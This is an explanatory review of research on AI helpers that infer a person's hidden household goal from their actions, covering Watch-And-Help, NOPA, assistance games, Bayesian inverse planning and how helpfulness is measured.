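# AI assistants that act alongside one person: inferring the goal and helping to reach it

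## The problem: helping without being told the goal

An AI assistant can help someone by working on the same task in the same environment, such as by fetching objects in a home, opening folders on a computer, or placing blocks in a building game. The person need not state the goal, because the assistant observes what they do, estimates what they are trying to achieve, and does part of the work. An adviser, such as the assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), has a narrower job because it can only inform or suggest.

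Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, describe a typical case from a simulated flat. A person wants to set the kitchen table for three. The helper can observe every object and every move the person makes, but it has no information about the table. At step 2 the person walks towards the dishwasher. At step 8 they take a fork, and the helper, idle until then, sets off to fetch a plate. At step 10 the person heads for the kitchen table, which settles where the things belong. Only later actions make it clear that the table is for three and not for one or two. (The person in this run is a simulated person, a program that knows the goal and plans its own steps.)

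The helper must work out what the person wants, whether help is useful now, and which action would help, and it may learn these at different times. The person's walk to the dishwasher makes goals involving the nearby apples and salmon unlikely, but too many other goals remain possible for fetching anything to be worthwhile. Once the person is holding a fork, they will probably need a plate whether the table is for one or for three, so the helper can usefully bring one well before it knows the whole goal. The helper may also know exactly what the person wants and still have nothing to do, because the person is already carrying the last glass.

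Acting on a wrong guess about the goal can be worse than doing nothing. In *Watch-And-Help*, a test in which the helper learns the goal from one demonstration, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) gave a competent helper random goals as a comparison. This helper frequently undid what the simulated person had just done, and the two came into conflict in 40% of the episodes.

### Goals and rooms in one notation

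Inferring people's goals from their actions is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the physical state of the world, such as the position and material of objects, from mental states, which a camera cannot record. The helper must account for beliefs as well as goals, because someone who wrongly thinks the forks are in a drawer will walk to the drawer, and a helper that ignores this belief will misunderstand why. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the helper should keep several goal hypotheses at once, each with a probability, and revise them at every step. A single best guess leaves out how unsure the helper is, which should affect whether it acts yet.

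To compare a goal with a room, a program needs both in the same notation. Household systems commonly use a scene graph. Its nodes are objects (and, in NOPA, people), and its edges are spatial relations, so a fork in the dishwasher becomes two nodes joined by an edge labelled "in". A goal predicate is one required fact about the final state, and a goal is a set of these with counts. Watch-And-Help writes "two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table" as ON(plate, dinnertable): 2 and ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1. The predicates refer to classes of object, so any two plates count. In the flat, the goal is three plates, three forks and three glasses of one kind, all on the kitchen table. The program can then check whether the task is finished by counting edges. A subgoal is a single fact that the helper could bring about next, such as one plate on the table.

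Even in this notation, a task can have many possible goals. NOPA's table-setting task has 12, which vary by the number of places (one to three), the type of glass (water or wine) and the table (kitchen or coffee). A person holding a fork could be working toward any of them. Loading the dishwasher and stocking the fridge have 315 possible goals each, and all five types of household task together have 661.

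A set of predicates also doesn't specify which actions would make them true, or in what order. Many helpers plan with Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible action sequences from the current state, simulates many of them, and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well so far. It then takes the first action of the best branch and can search again when the situation changes. NOPA uses this search both to predict what the person would do under each goal hypothesis and to plan the helper's own errands. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) combines the search with a neural network that learns by trial and error.

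### The hidden-goal decision problem

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalizes the problem by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. In that model, the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state, and each action earns a reward. The paper adds a second actor and a goal that only one of the two can observe.

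| Part of the problem | In the flat |
|---|---|
| States, *S* | Where every object and both actors are |
| Goals, *G* | The finite list of things the person might want |
| The person's actions, *A* | Walk, open, take, put down |
| The helper's actions, *A′* | Much the same, plus "do nothing" |
| Transition function, *T* | How likely each action is to lead to each next state |
| Reward, *R* | For example, −1 for every action until the table is ready |
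| The person's policy, *π* | How the person tends to act, given the state and the goal |

Each episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The person and the helper take turns until one of them completes the goal or time runs out. They share an objective, and all rewards count from the person's point of view. The helper must choose actions that maximise the expected total reward. Since "do nothing" is one of its possible actions, the same calculation determines both whether to help and how. The person's policy need not be optimal, which matters for use with real people.

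The helper can observe every plate, but the best action also depends on the person's goal, which it cannot observe. The complete state therefore includes both the room and the goal. Fern and colleagues describe this as a set of parallel problems, with one ordinary decision process for each possible goal. All of them have the same rooms and objects, and the helper is in one of them but cannot tell which. The whole problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker must act on probabilities over whatever it cannot observe.

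The helper therefore needs a memory. For example, the person may be standing at the open dishwasher with a fork in one hand. If they have just taken the fork out of the machine, they are probably setting a table, and a clean plate would help. If they have carried it over from the sink, they are probably loading the machine, and the helper should be collecting dirty plates. The visible state is the same in both cases, so the helper's policy has to depend on the whole sequence of states and actions.

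Exact solutions are feasible only for small cases. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if every action has a predictable outcome, because the person's behaviour can still be unpredictable. However, the proof relies on unusual people whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the episode is over. An ordinary action such as fetching forks reveals far more, so approximate methods may still work.

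### The person as a second player

The hidden-goal model treats the person as part of the environment, behaving according to *π* while the helper adapts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the person a player in a game, where a human and a robot act in a shared world and receive identical rewards. The reward function contains a parameter, *θ*, that only the human observes, though both players know the initial probability of each value. Researchers now call this an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the name to Fern's model, and point out that *θ* can encode any kind of goal, even the set of tests a program should pass. The reward is always the person's, so a helper that learns that someone wants coffee should bring them coffee, not start wanting it too.

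Treating the person as a player matters because people can then choose actions partly for what those actions reveal, and the action that is best for a person working alone can inform a helper poorly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person first makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and the helper then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A helper that assumes they are acting as they would alone learns only that paperclips are worth more than staples. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its estimate for a paperclip rises to 0.75, and it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person had made one of each, their own reward would have been 0.04 lower, but the helper would have made 50 of each,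 worth 50.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a block-building example in which a helper misreads the person and builds the wrong shape. Two blocks are in place, and there are two candidate shapes. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other can continue equally well at the side or on top. The person puts a block at the side. A helper that models the person as working alone gives this move a probability of 1 under the true shape and ½ under the other, so by Bayes' rule a starting belief *b* in the true shape becomes 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* was ¼, it rises only to 0.4, so the helper still favours the wrong shape and completes it. No other move by the person would have prevented this. A helper that expects the person to be communicating can identify the right shape from the same move, because anyone who wanted the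 other shape would have built upwards to avoid confusion.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a kitchen. Critics object that such readings go wrong if the person is not trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a helper built this way at least responds more strongly to what the person does, which gives the person more control whatever their intentions. That seems right for their blocks, but their proof covers only games in which a single move can identify the goal, and setting a table takes many moves before the number of places is clear. NOPA stays closer to Fern's model, with a simulated person who does the task without trying to teach.

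Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and on the helper's belief, meaning its probabilities for the different values of *θ*. The helper can therefore summarize the entire history as one set of probabilities. It must still plan over how those probabilities might change, which keeps exact solutions intractable in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) partly addresses this problem for a person and a helper who interact over many rounds. Its learning algorithms run in polynomial time, but the guarantee is approximate, with a target of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the optimum.

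### Measuring the help

The household tests usually score a helper by speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number needed with the helper, minus one. The score is negative if the helper makes the task take longer. If setting the table takes 60 steps alone and 40 with the helper, the speedup is 60/40 − 1 = 0.5, which means the helper saved a third of the time, not half. In general, the share of time saved is the speedup divided by one plus the speedup, so halving the time takes a speedup of 1.

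Papers report speedup as either a ratio or a percentage. NOPA uses a ratio, and its oracle helper, which is given the true goal from the start and serves as an upper reference, reaches 1.29. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula but report percentages. Their best household result is 19.1%, or 0.191 as a ratio. For a single task, a speedup of 1.29 would mean 56% fewer steps, and one of 0.191 would mean 16% fewer.

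*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) also hides the goal predicates from the helper, but it reports "efficiency improvement", which differs from speedup. It measures the share of target objects delivered within a time limit, with and without the helper, and divides the change by the larger of the two shares. In the task without physical constraints, the simulated person delivered 53% of the objects alone and 77% with an oracle helper. The efficiency improvement is therefore the 24-point gain divided by 77, or 0.31. Dividing by 53 instead would have given 0.45. Unlike speedup, efficiency improvement can never exceed 1.

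## Watch-And-Help: learning the goal from one demonstration

The household tasks in NOPA extend an earlier test, Watch-And-Help, which Puig and colleagues published in 2021. In most earlier research on people and robots working together, both were told the goal at the start, or the list of possible goals was short. In Watch-And-Help the list is long, and the helper's only evidence of the goal is one earlier demonstration of the person doing the same task.

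Each task has two stages. In the Watch stage, the helper, Bob, sees a simulated person, Alice, carry out a household task once, from start to finish, and infers her goal. In the Help stage, the two are in a different flat with the objects in new places, and Bob must help Alice reach the same goal in as few steps as possible. Bob has access to Alice's goal during training, but only to the demonstration during testing.

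The helper can't just copy what it saw, because it has to work in a different flat. Alice may have taken two plates from a kitchen cabinet in the first flat, but in the second the plates could be in another room. Only the final state she was working towards stays the same, so the helper has to infer it from the demonstration.

### Goals and test sets

A goal consists of two to eight predicates of 30 possible types, which belong to five activities.

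| Activity | Objects | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the table | Plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | Dinner table |
| Putting away groceries | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | Fridge |
| Preparing a meal | The same seven items, plus a coffee pot | Dinner table |
| Washing dishes | Plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | Dishwasher |
| Reading a book with a snack | Cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | Coffee table |

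The reading activity also requires Alice to hold a book and sit on the sofa, two predicates that a helper cannot satisfy for her.

Many objects have more than one possible destination. An apple may belong in the fridge, on the dinner table or on the coffee table, and a wine glass may belong on the table or in the dishwasher. A helper that has worked out only which objects Alice needs could therefore put them all in the wrong place.

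The training set has 1,011 tasks, and a further 5,303 demonstrations are used only to train goal inference. Puig and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a planning program rather than recording people. The two test sets have 100 tasks each. Their goals are combinations of predicates that never occur in training, and the Help stage takes place in two flats that are new to the helper. In the first test set, as in training, all the predicates in a goal come from one activity. In the second, they come from two, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes.

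An episode succeeds when every predicate in Alice's goal is true, and fails if this doesn't happen within 250 steps. The researchers report the success rate, the speedup and a combined score, which gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.004 for every step taken. Finishing at step 100 scores 0.6, and a failure scores −1.

### The simulated home and the simulated person

The tasks run in VirtualHome-Social, an extension of the household simulator VirtualHome that lets several characters act at once. Puig Fernández (2023) explains in the doctoral thesis *VirtualHome* that simulation lets researchers develop helpers safely and in large numbers of trials before putting them in real homes. The simulator has seven flats. A character can walk, open, close, grab and put things down, moves one metre per step, and has an average of 167 possible actions at any moment. The simulator can supply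 camera images, but the helpers in the paper work from scene graphs, so the results leave out any errors a vision system would make.

Each character can observe only the objects in the same room that are not inside a closed container. Much of the work is therefore searching, and Alice needs to keep track of what she has and hasn't found. In NOPA, by contrast, both characters have a full view of the flat.

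At the start, the program that controls Alice has a list of the objects in the flat but not their locations. For each object, it keeps a probability distribution over possible locations, which starts out uniform. If she opens a cabinet and finds an apple but no wine glass, the program rules out the cabinet for the glass and records where the apple is. It then draws one complete arrangement of the flat from these probabilities and plans as though that arrangement were true. It redraws an object's location only when Alice sees something that contradicts it. Redrawing at every step could make her set off for the fridge and then turn round without having seen anything new.

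The program plans at two levels, which Puig and colleagues illustrate in their conference talk with the example of putting glasses in the dishwasher. At the upper level, Monte Carlo tree search orders the subgoals: put the glass in the dishwasher, then the cup, then close the dishwasher door. At the lower level, regression planning works backwards from the subgoal until it reaches an action Alice can take now. For the glass to be in the dishwasher, she must be at the dishwasher holding it. To hold it she must have grabbed it, and to grab it she must first walk to it. After she takes that one action, the program updates its beliefs and makes a new plan in about 0.05 seconds.

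Because the program replans at every step, Alice can react to what the helper does. Once she sees that the helper has put a plate on the table, she stops looking for that plate. The plans are reasonable but not perfect, and researchers can make them better or worse by changing the number of simulations in the tree search. An added rule makes Alice close cupboards she has finished with, as most people would at home.

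To check how humanlike the program's behavior was, Puig and colleagues showed eight people videos of the 30 tasks, with the character controlled by either the program or a human player. The viewers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the character behaved like a human with the given goal. The program averaged 3.38 and the human players 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few raters, and ratings that varied by almost a full point, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Some viewers noticed that the human players wasted less time looking in unlikely places.

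### Inferring the goal from the demonstration

The goal classifier is a neural network that processes the demonstration one state at a time. A Transformer, a network that relates every item in a set to every other, first encodes the objects visible in each state. The encoded states then pass in order through an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at each step. The program averages the LSTM's output over the demonstration and passes the result to 30 small classifiers, one for each type of predicate. Each classifier estimates a count, such as two plates on the dinner table. Together the counts form a single inferred goal, which the helper treats as correct.

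The researchers scored the inferred goals by precision (the share of predicted predicates that were correct) and recall (the share of true predicates that the classifier found).

| Input to the classifier | Goals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state in the demonstration | One activity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The last observation only | One activity | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Alice's actions | One activity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
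| Every state in the demonstration | Two activities mixed | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Chance would give a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.09. The last observation alone is fairly informative, but it doesn't show how the flat got that way. A plate on the table at the end might have been there from the beginning, and food that Alice has shut in the fridge may be out of view. Using the whole demonstration raises recall a good deal but precision only slightly. About one in seven of the predicted predicates is still wrong. These false predicates are probably more harmful than missed ones, because they make the helper carry things to places where Alice doesn't want them, while a missed predicate leaves her to do that part herself.

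With Alice's actions as input, the classifier makes almost no mistakes. This suggests that the demonstrations contain nearly everything needed to identify the goal, and that the hard part is inferring it from changes in the room. The accuracy also reflects Alice's behavior, since she searches, fetches, delivers and closes doors but does nothing unrelated to the task. A real person might stop to make coffee while setting the table, and Alice's demonstrations give the classifier no training examples of that.

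The scores fall sharply when a goal mixes two activities. Puig and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that the network learned which predicates tended to occur together in training and did not generalize to new mixtures. Using a separate classifier for each predicate did not prevent this, because all 30 depend on the same summary of the demonstration.

### The helpers and how they ranked

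In every helper except the random one, an upper level chooses a subgoal from the inferred goal and a lower level chooses the next action towards it. The planning helper uses the same tree search and regression planning as Alice, but has its own view of the flat and its own beliefs about where things are. The hybrid helper learned its upper level by trial and error and uses regression planning for the lower level. The fully learned helper learned both levels by trial and error. For comparison, the researchers added a helper that acts at random and oracle helpers, which here also have complete knowledge of the flat.

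While training the upper level, the helper received 2 points whenever a goal predicate became true, whether Alice or the helper had made it true, and lost 0.1 points per step. It therefore had nothing to gain from competing with Alice for a plate she was about to deliver. It trained first alone and then alongside her, with the true goal available throughout. The lower level trained only alone, over 100,000 episodes of grabbing the right object and another 26,000 of putting it in the right place.

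Apart from the oracles, the planning helper with the true goal performed best. It also took account of Alice's plan and removed from its own list whichever subgoal she was about to pursue, so its lead reflects better coordination as well as better knowledge of the goal. The planning and hybrid helpers still gave effective help with inferred goals.

The fully learned helper did no better than the random one, which made no significant difference compared with Alice working alone. The fully learned and hybrid helpers have the same upper level, so the fault must lie in the lower one. In most failures, the helper picked up the right object but failed to put it where it belonged. This is evidence that household actions were hard to learn by trial and error with the methods of the time. The hybrid helper had learned to choose how to help in the same way and did well, so the result doesn't show that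 this choice was hard to learn.

Random actions did sometimes speed Alice up, mainly because the helper opened containers. In an example from the talk, Alice is looking for wine when the helper opens a cabinet with a bottle inside, and she walks over and takes it. Helpers can also mislead her. In another example, the helper takes an apple out of a cabinet while Alice is elsewhere, and she goes back to the cabinet for an apple that is no longer there. The helpers also sometimes blocked her path because they did not plan their routes around hers.

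The planning helper had a more serious problem with mixed activities. Alice finished 95.4% of these tasks within the limit when working alone, but only 88.6% with the helper, even though the average speedup was 0.21. Puig and colleagues attribute the helper's weaker results here to less accurate goal inference. Someone who minds an unfinished task more than a slow one might reasonably prefer to work alone.

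### When a capable helper has the wrong goal

The planning helper, when given random goals, came into conflict with Alice in 40% of episodes. The figure was 65% for putting away groceries and preparing a meal. The lists of predicates suggest this is because most grocery items have more possible destinations than other objects. All seven grocery items also belong to the meal activity, where they go on the dinner table, and five of them could go on the coffee table as well. Plates, forks and glasses have only one alternative destination, so a random goal is less likely to send them somewhere Alice doesn't want them.

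Puig and colleagues describe one such conflict over a wine glass. Alice wants it on the dinner table, and the helper has the dishwasher as its destination. The helper puts the glass in the dishwasher, Alice takes it back to the table, and the helper moves it again. Each program is planning sensibly for its own goal. Every time the glass moves, one of them finds a predicate unsatisfied and sets out to restore it, so the loop can go on until time runs out. The helper's competence is what makes it so disruptive here, since a helper acting at random would be unlikely to undo the same piece of work again and again. (Human players who met this problem finished the rest of the task first and then went back to the glass.)

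More recent work suggests that this risk is not limited to one simulator. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) studied robots that anticipate what a household will need without being told. Researchers had usually tested such robots on static datasets or human models that do not react to the robot. Patel and Chernova instead used a simulated person that adapts to the robot using a language model. Earlier methods did far worse in this test than in the static ones, and some of them created more work than they saved. The measure counts the effort a person spends undoing or redoing things, as Alice must with the wine glass.

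Alice is less static than the models they criticize, because she replans after every change. But she never postpones a disputed subgoal in response to the helper's actions, and she doesn't estimate the helper's goal. Conflicts with a helper pursuing a random goal may therefore be somewhat worse in simulation than they would be with a person, who can work around the helper.

### A goal fixed in advance

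The helper in Watch-And-Help infers a goal before the Help stage begins and never revises it, even though everything Alice does in the second flat is further evidence about what she wants. When she takes the wine glass back out of the dishwasher, she shows about as clearly as she can that the inferred goal is wrong. Puig and colleagues drew this conclusion from their results and called for helpers that treat such corrections as evidence.

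The design also needs a complete demonstration of the task, done with the same goal that the person has now. That goal can change, for example when someone who set the table for two yesterday has guests tonight. Training the classifier requires a fixed list of predicates and thousands of demonstrations with known goals. Such demonstrations are easy to produce in a simulator, because the planning program starts from the goal, but they would be much harder to obtain in real homes. Patel and Chernova raise the same objection to more recent goal-inference methods, noting that someone would have to label a great deal of past behaviour.

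Alice also cannot tell the helper that it has made a mistake. A later variant, Communicative Watch-And-Help, adds messages of up to 500 characters and keeps the 250-step limit. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes the agents in this version as receiving a common goal, so they no longer have to infer one. Online Watch-And-Help, which Puig and colleagues introduced in NOPA, instead removes the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal from what the person is doing now. Zhang and colleagues used this online version for their household experiments in 2026.

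## Inferring the goal while the person is still acting

The helper in Online Watch-And-Help has no demonstration to learn from, so it needs a usable estimate of the person's goal well before they have finished. Most methods for this use inverse planning, which means inferring the goal that would best explain the person's actions. For example, walking to the dishwasher makes much more sense if someone needs the clean forks inside it than if they are putting apples in the fridge.

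### Bayes' rule for goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed this idea in probabilities to explain how people make sense of each other's behaviour. They started from Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the goal was before the person did anything. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way in this environment. The helper multiplies the two for every goal and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

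Suppose a person has one of three goals, all equally likely at the start. Clean forks are in the dishwasher and dirty plates are by the sink. The person opens the dishwasher and then walks to the sink.

| Goal | Likelihood of opening the dishwasher | Probability afterwards | Likelihood of walking to the sink | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
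| Load the dishwasher | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Stock the fridge | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Because the priors are equal, the first update divides each likelihood by their total, 0.95. The results serve as the priors for the second update, which reverses the order of the top two goals. A helper that had settled on table-setting after the first action would now be fetching plates needlessly. Because each update multiplies the prior by the likelihood, if the helper had given "load the dishwasher" a likelihood of 0 for the first action, no later action could have raised that goal's probability above 0.

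The priors need not be equal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, gives a higher prior to goals that are closer to the person. Actions differ in how much they reveal about the goal. If crossing the kitchen is the right move for every goal, seeing the person do it doesn't change the probabilities. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states in which different goals require different actions.

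### Allowing for imperfect choices

The likelihoods have to come from a human model. If the model assumes that people always take the best route to their goal, any detour has a likelihood of zero. The usual remedy is to assume noisy rationality, under which people tend to choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The softmax formula expresses this:

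P(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(−*β* *C*(*s*, *a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(−*β* *C*(*s*, *a′*, *g*))

Here *C* is the lowest total cost of reaching goal *g* from state *s* when the first action is *a*, and the sum runs over every action *a′* the person could take. The parameter *β* sets how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose one action leads to the goal in 10 steps and the only alternative takes 12. The person takes the better action with probability 0.88 when *β* = 1 and 0.98 when *β* = 2. When *β* = 0, the two actions are equally likely. No action has a probability of exactly zero, so a single action can't rule out a goal.

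Baker and colleagues tested this model against human judgement. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused. In some mazes the dot moved round a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shorter route to one of the goals. Viewers rated that goal as less likely even before the dot had turned towards any of the three, as the model predicts.

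The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the average ratings when the goal was fixed, and 0.97 when it could change along the way. The fixed-goal version could explain a dot that changed direction only by assuming much noisier behavior, so its best-fitting *β* was 0.5 instead of 2. However, a crude rule based only on the dot's latest movement reached 0.96, so most of the animations did not distinguish between the rival explanations. The rule failed mainly when the latest step was ambiguous and the earlier path was not, which is common in a kitchen because people pass through the same spot on many different errands.

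The softmax formula models only random mistakes, a limit that *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* acknowledges. A person with a false belief about where the forks are makes the same mistake every time, and no value of *β* describes that well.

### Plan recognition as planning

Computing these costs for every state and every goal is feasible in a small maze but not in a flat full of objects. Ramírez and Geffner (2009) showed in *Plan Recognition as Planning* that an ordinary planning program could infer goals from one observed sequence at a time. Their method kept a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it included the observed actions, so a single detour was enough to exclude the true goal.

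In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* replaced this yes-or-no test with a comparison of two costs. For each goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood of the observations is 1/(1 + exp(*β*Δ)), where *β* is a positive constant. The likelihood is high when the person's actions were an efficient way to reach the goal and low when they wasted effort.

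In one example, a walker on a grid has six possible destinations, A to F, and takes an indirect path to E. The 2009 method rejects all six. After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes the path so far has length 11.2, and the shortest that doesn't has length 8.1, so Δ is about 3.2. For C, Δ is only 0.8. With *β* = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C explains the path much better, but A remains possible. By step 11, E is the most likely destination.

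Comparing against plans that avoid the observed actions, rather than against the best plan overall, can distinguish between goals that those actions serve equally well. Suppose a walker who cannot move diagonally takes one step forward. One possible goal is straight ahead, and two others are ahead to the left and right. The step wastes no effort for any of them. But someone heading left or right could equally well have begun by going sideways, while someone heading straight ahead would have wasted effort with any other first step. The step is therefore most expected from someone heading straight ahead, and the comparison gives that goal the highest probability.

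This method is slow because it must solve two planning problems for every goal. Ramírez and Geffner tested it on working out which of 20 words someone is spelling with lettered blocks. An optimal planner needed 20 to 35 minutes per case on the hardware of the time. A fast approximate planner took under a minute, but with half of the actions visible, its top-ranked words included the true one only 54% of the time. NOPA's 661 household goals would require solving 1,322 planning problems for each update. Faster computers are only a partial solution, because recognizing goals this way is as hard as planning itself in the worst case. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) points this out in arguing for language models, which need a single pass.

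### Plans that fail

Comparing costs works only while the person can still reach the goal. A character in a maze of locked doors might want a blue gem and use up a key to get closer to it, without realizing which keys the whole route needs. If no plan that includes these actions can reach the gem, the method would rule it out, even though it is the one goal that explains them. A helper needs to recognize this situation, because a person whose plan is failing may need help most.

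*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by modeling the imperfection in the person's planning instead of in their individual actions. In the model, the person searches for a plan up to a randomly chosen limit, carries out the most promising partial plan found, and then searches again. A short search can lead to a bad plan, so the person who wasted the key could still have been trying to get the gem.

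The inference runs online, updating after every action. The program keeps a set of weighted hypotheses called particles, each with a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the program extends only the plans that have run out, then raises or lowers each particle's weight according to how well its plan matches what happened. If too few particles carry most of the weight, it replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. It can also propose a goal that is missing from the set but now looks plausible, which lets it recover a goal it dropped too early.

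In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with this method's and only 0.51 with those of a method that put softmax noise on single actions. The reason is visible in one path, where the character picks up a key, sets off in a direction that suggests the yellow gem, and then turns back for a second key. At that point the human viewers switched their guess to the blue gem, but the softmax method still rated yellow as more likely because it treated turning back as another random slip.

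The method also worked reasonably well on the behaviour of real people. In a test with five players, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word-spelling task, measured three quarters of the way through. But the maze had only three possible goals and the spelling task only five words, and each spelling step still took about four seconds on average.

### Direct prediction and inverse planning

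A neural network can infer the goal without planning. After training on recorded behaviour with known goals, it takes the person's actions as input and outputs a goal in one pass, however many possible goals there are. But it may do badly in situations unlike its training data. Puig and colleagues argue that inverse planning often does better there, because a planner can work out sensible behaviour even in a flat that nobody has seen before.

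In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues trained two such networks to predict whether a simulated character was currently trying to find an object, go to it or pick it up. Accuracy was between 75% and 91% when training mixed all 32 types of character, but between 37% and 56% when the types came one after another and never returned. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. The networks had trained on every type at some point, so part of the drop is probably due to forgetting. Still, a helper that learns in one home after another would face similar conditions. Goals outside the training are another difficulty. According to *GRAML* (2025), most learned methods do not explicitly deal with them, although one called GRNet does.

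Inverse planning is slow because of the planning; Bayes' rule adds almost no computation. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a Bayesian program that infers which target a person is steering a cursor towards. It calculates likelihoods from the angle and size of each input, without any search. The program identified the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% of the time after half of it. Likelihoods for household goals can't be calculated this simply. Zhang and colleagues consider the number of hypotheses and the computation their likelihoods require reason enough to train a language model to output goals and probabilities directly.

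Another solution is to let a fast method suggest goals and a planner check them. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does this for the block-spelling task, this time allowing any English word of three to eight letters, which gives between 145 and 807 candidates depending on the blocks. The program uses statistics about which letters go together to complete the letters stacked so far, then weights the resulting words by inverse planning. For example, if someone puts an "i" on top of "nk", the program proposes "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on the "p" block, letter statistics alone would still favour "pink", but the weight of "pink" falls sharply because nobody spelling that word would bury the "p".

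This combination was about as accurate as checking every word and needed far fewer hypotheses. It also matched the guesses of 100 participants slightly better than exhaustive checking or letter statistics did, partly because both the people and the program held on to misleading early guesses. Sharing these mistakes makes the program a better model of human observers, but an assistant would do better without them.

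### How NOPA infers the goal

Puig and colleagues use the same division of labour in NOPA, with a simpler check. The procedure runs as follows.

1. A neural network compares the flat at the start of the task with the flat now, and the program draws 20 complete goals from the network's output.
2. For each goal, tree search predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps. Each goal and its predicted plan form one hypothesis.
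3. Whenever the person acts, the program checks whether the action is part of each predicted plan, and drops every hypothesis whose plan lacks it.
4. The share of surviving hypotheses that include a fact, such as a plate on the kitchen table, serves as the probability that the person needs it.
5. When no hypotheses remain, or after 15 steps, the program draws 20 new goals based on the latest state.

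In the table-setting example, the program dropped the goals involving nearby apples and salmon by step 2, because a person with those goals would not have walked to the dishwasher. The helper can then use the probabilities in step 4 to plan its actions.

Several of the 20 hypotheses may have the same goal but different plans, such as fetching the forks first or the glasses first. There is usually more than one way to reach a goal, so NOPA keeps a goal as long as at least one plan for it remains among the hypotheses. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* handles the same problem by averaging the likelihood over several policies for each goal.

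The network receives only the first and current states because it was trained only on episodes of the person working alone. A helper changes the order and timing in which plates reach the table, so a network trained on whole sequences would receive sequences unlike any in its training. The total change since the start depends less on order and timing. It also retains some useful history, such as whether the fork in the person's hand came from the dishwasher or the sink.

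The total change also includes whatever the helper has moved. If the helper wrongly puts a wine glass on the coffee table, the glass becomes part of the network's evidence about what the person wants. The check in step 3 partly counteracts this because it uses only the person's actions. Puig and colleagues found that removing the check made the helper much less useful.

### When the person does something unexpected

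NOPA's check gives every action a likelihood of either one or zero, as did Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method, which they replaced because it could not tolerate noise. NOPA's check is somewhat less strict, since the action can appear anywhere in the predicted plan and the plan need not be optimal. But if a person has a 5% chance on each step of doing something that the plan for their true goal doesn't contain, the chance that this plan passes the check on all 15 steps is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%.

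Losing the true goal does the most harm when wrong goals remain. Suppose 18 of the 20 hypotheses are about setting the table and two are about stocking the fridge. The person is setting the table, but notices an apple on the counter and puts it in the fridge before going back to the forks. All 18 table-setting hypotheses disappear. Both remaining hypotheses are about stocking the fridge, so the program assigns that goal a probability of 1, and the helper may fetch the salmon.

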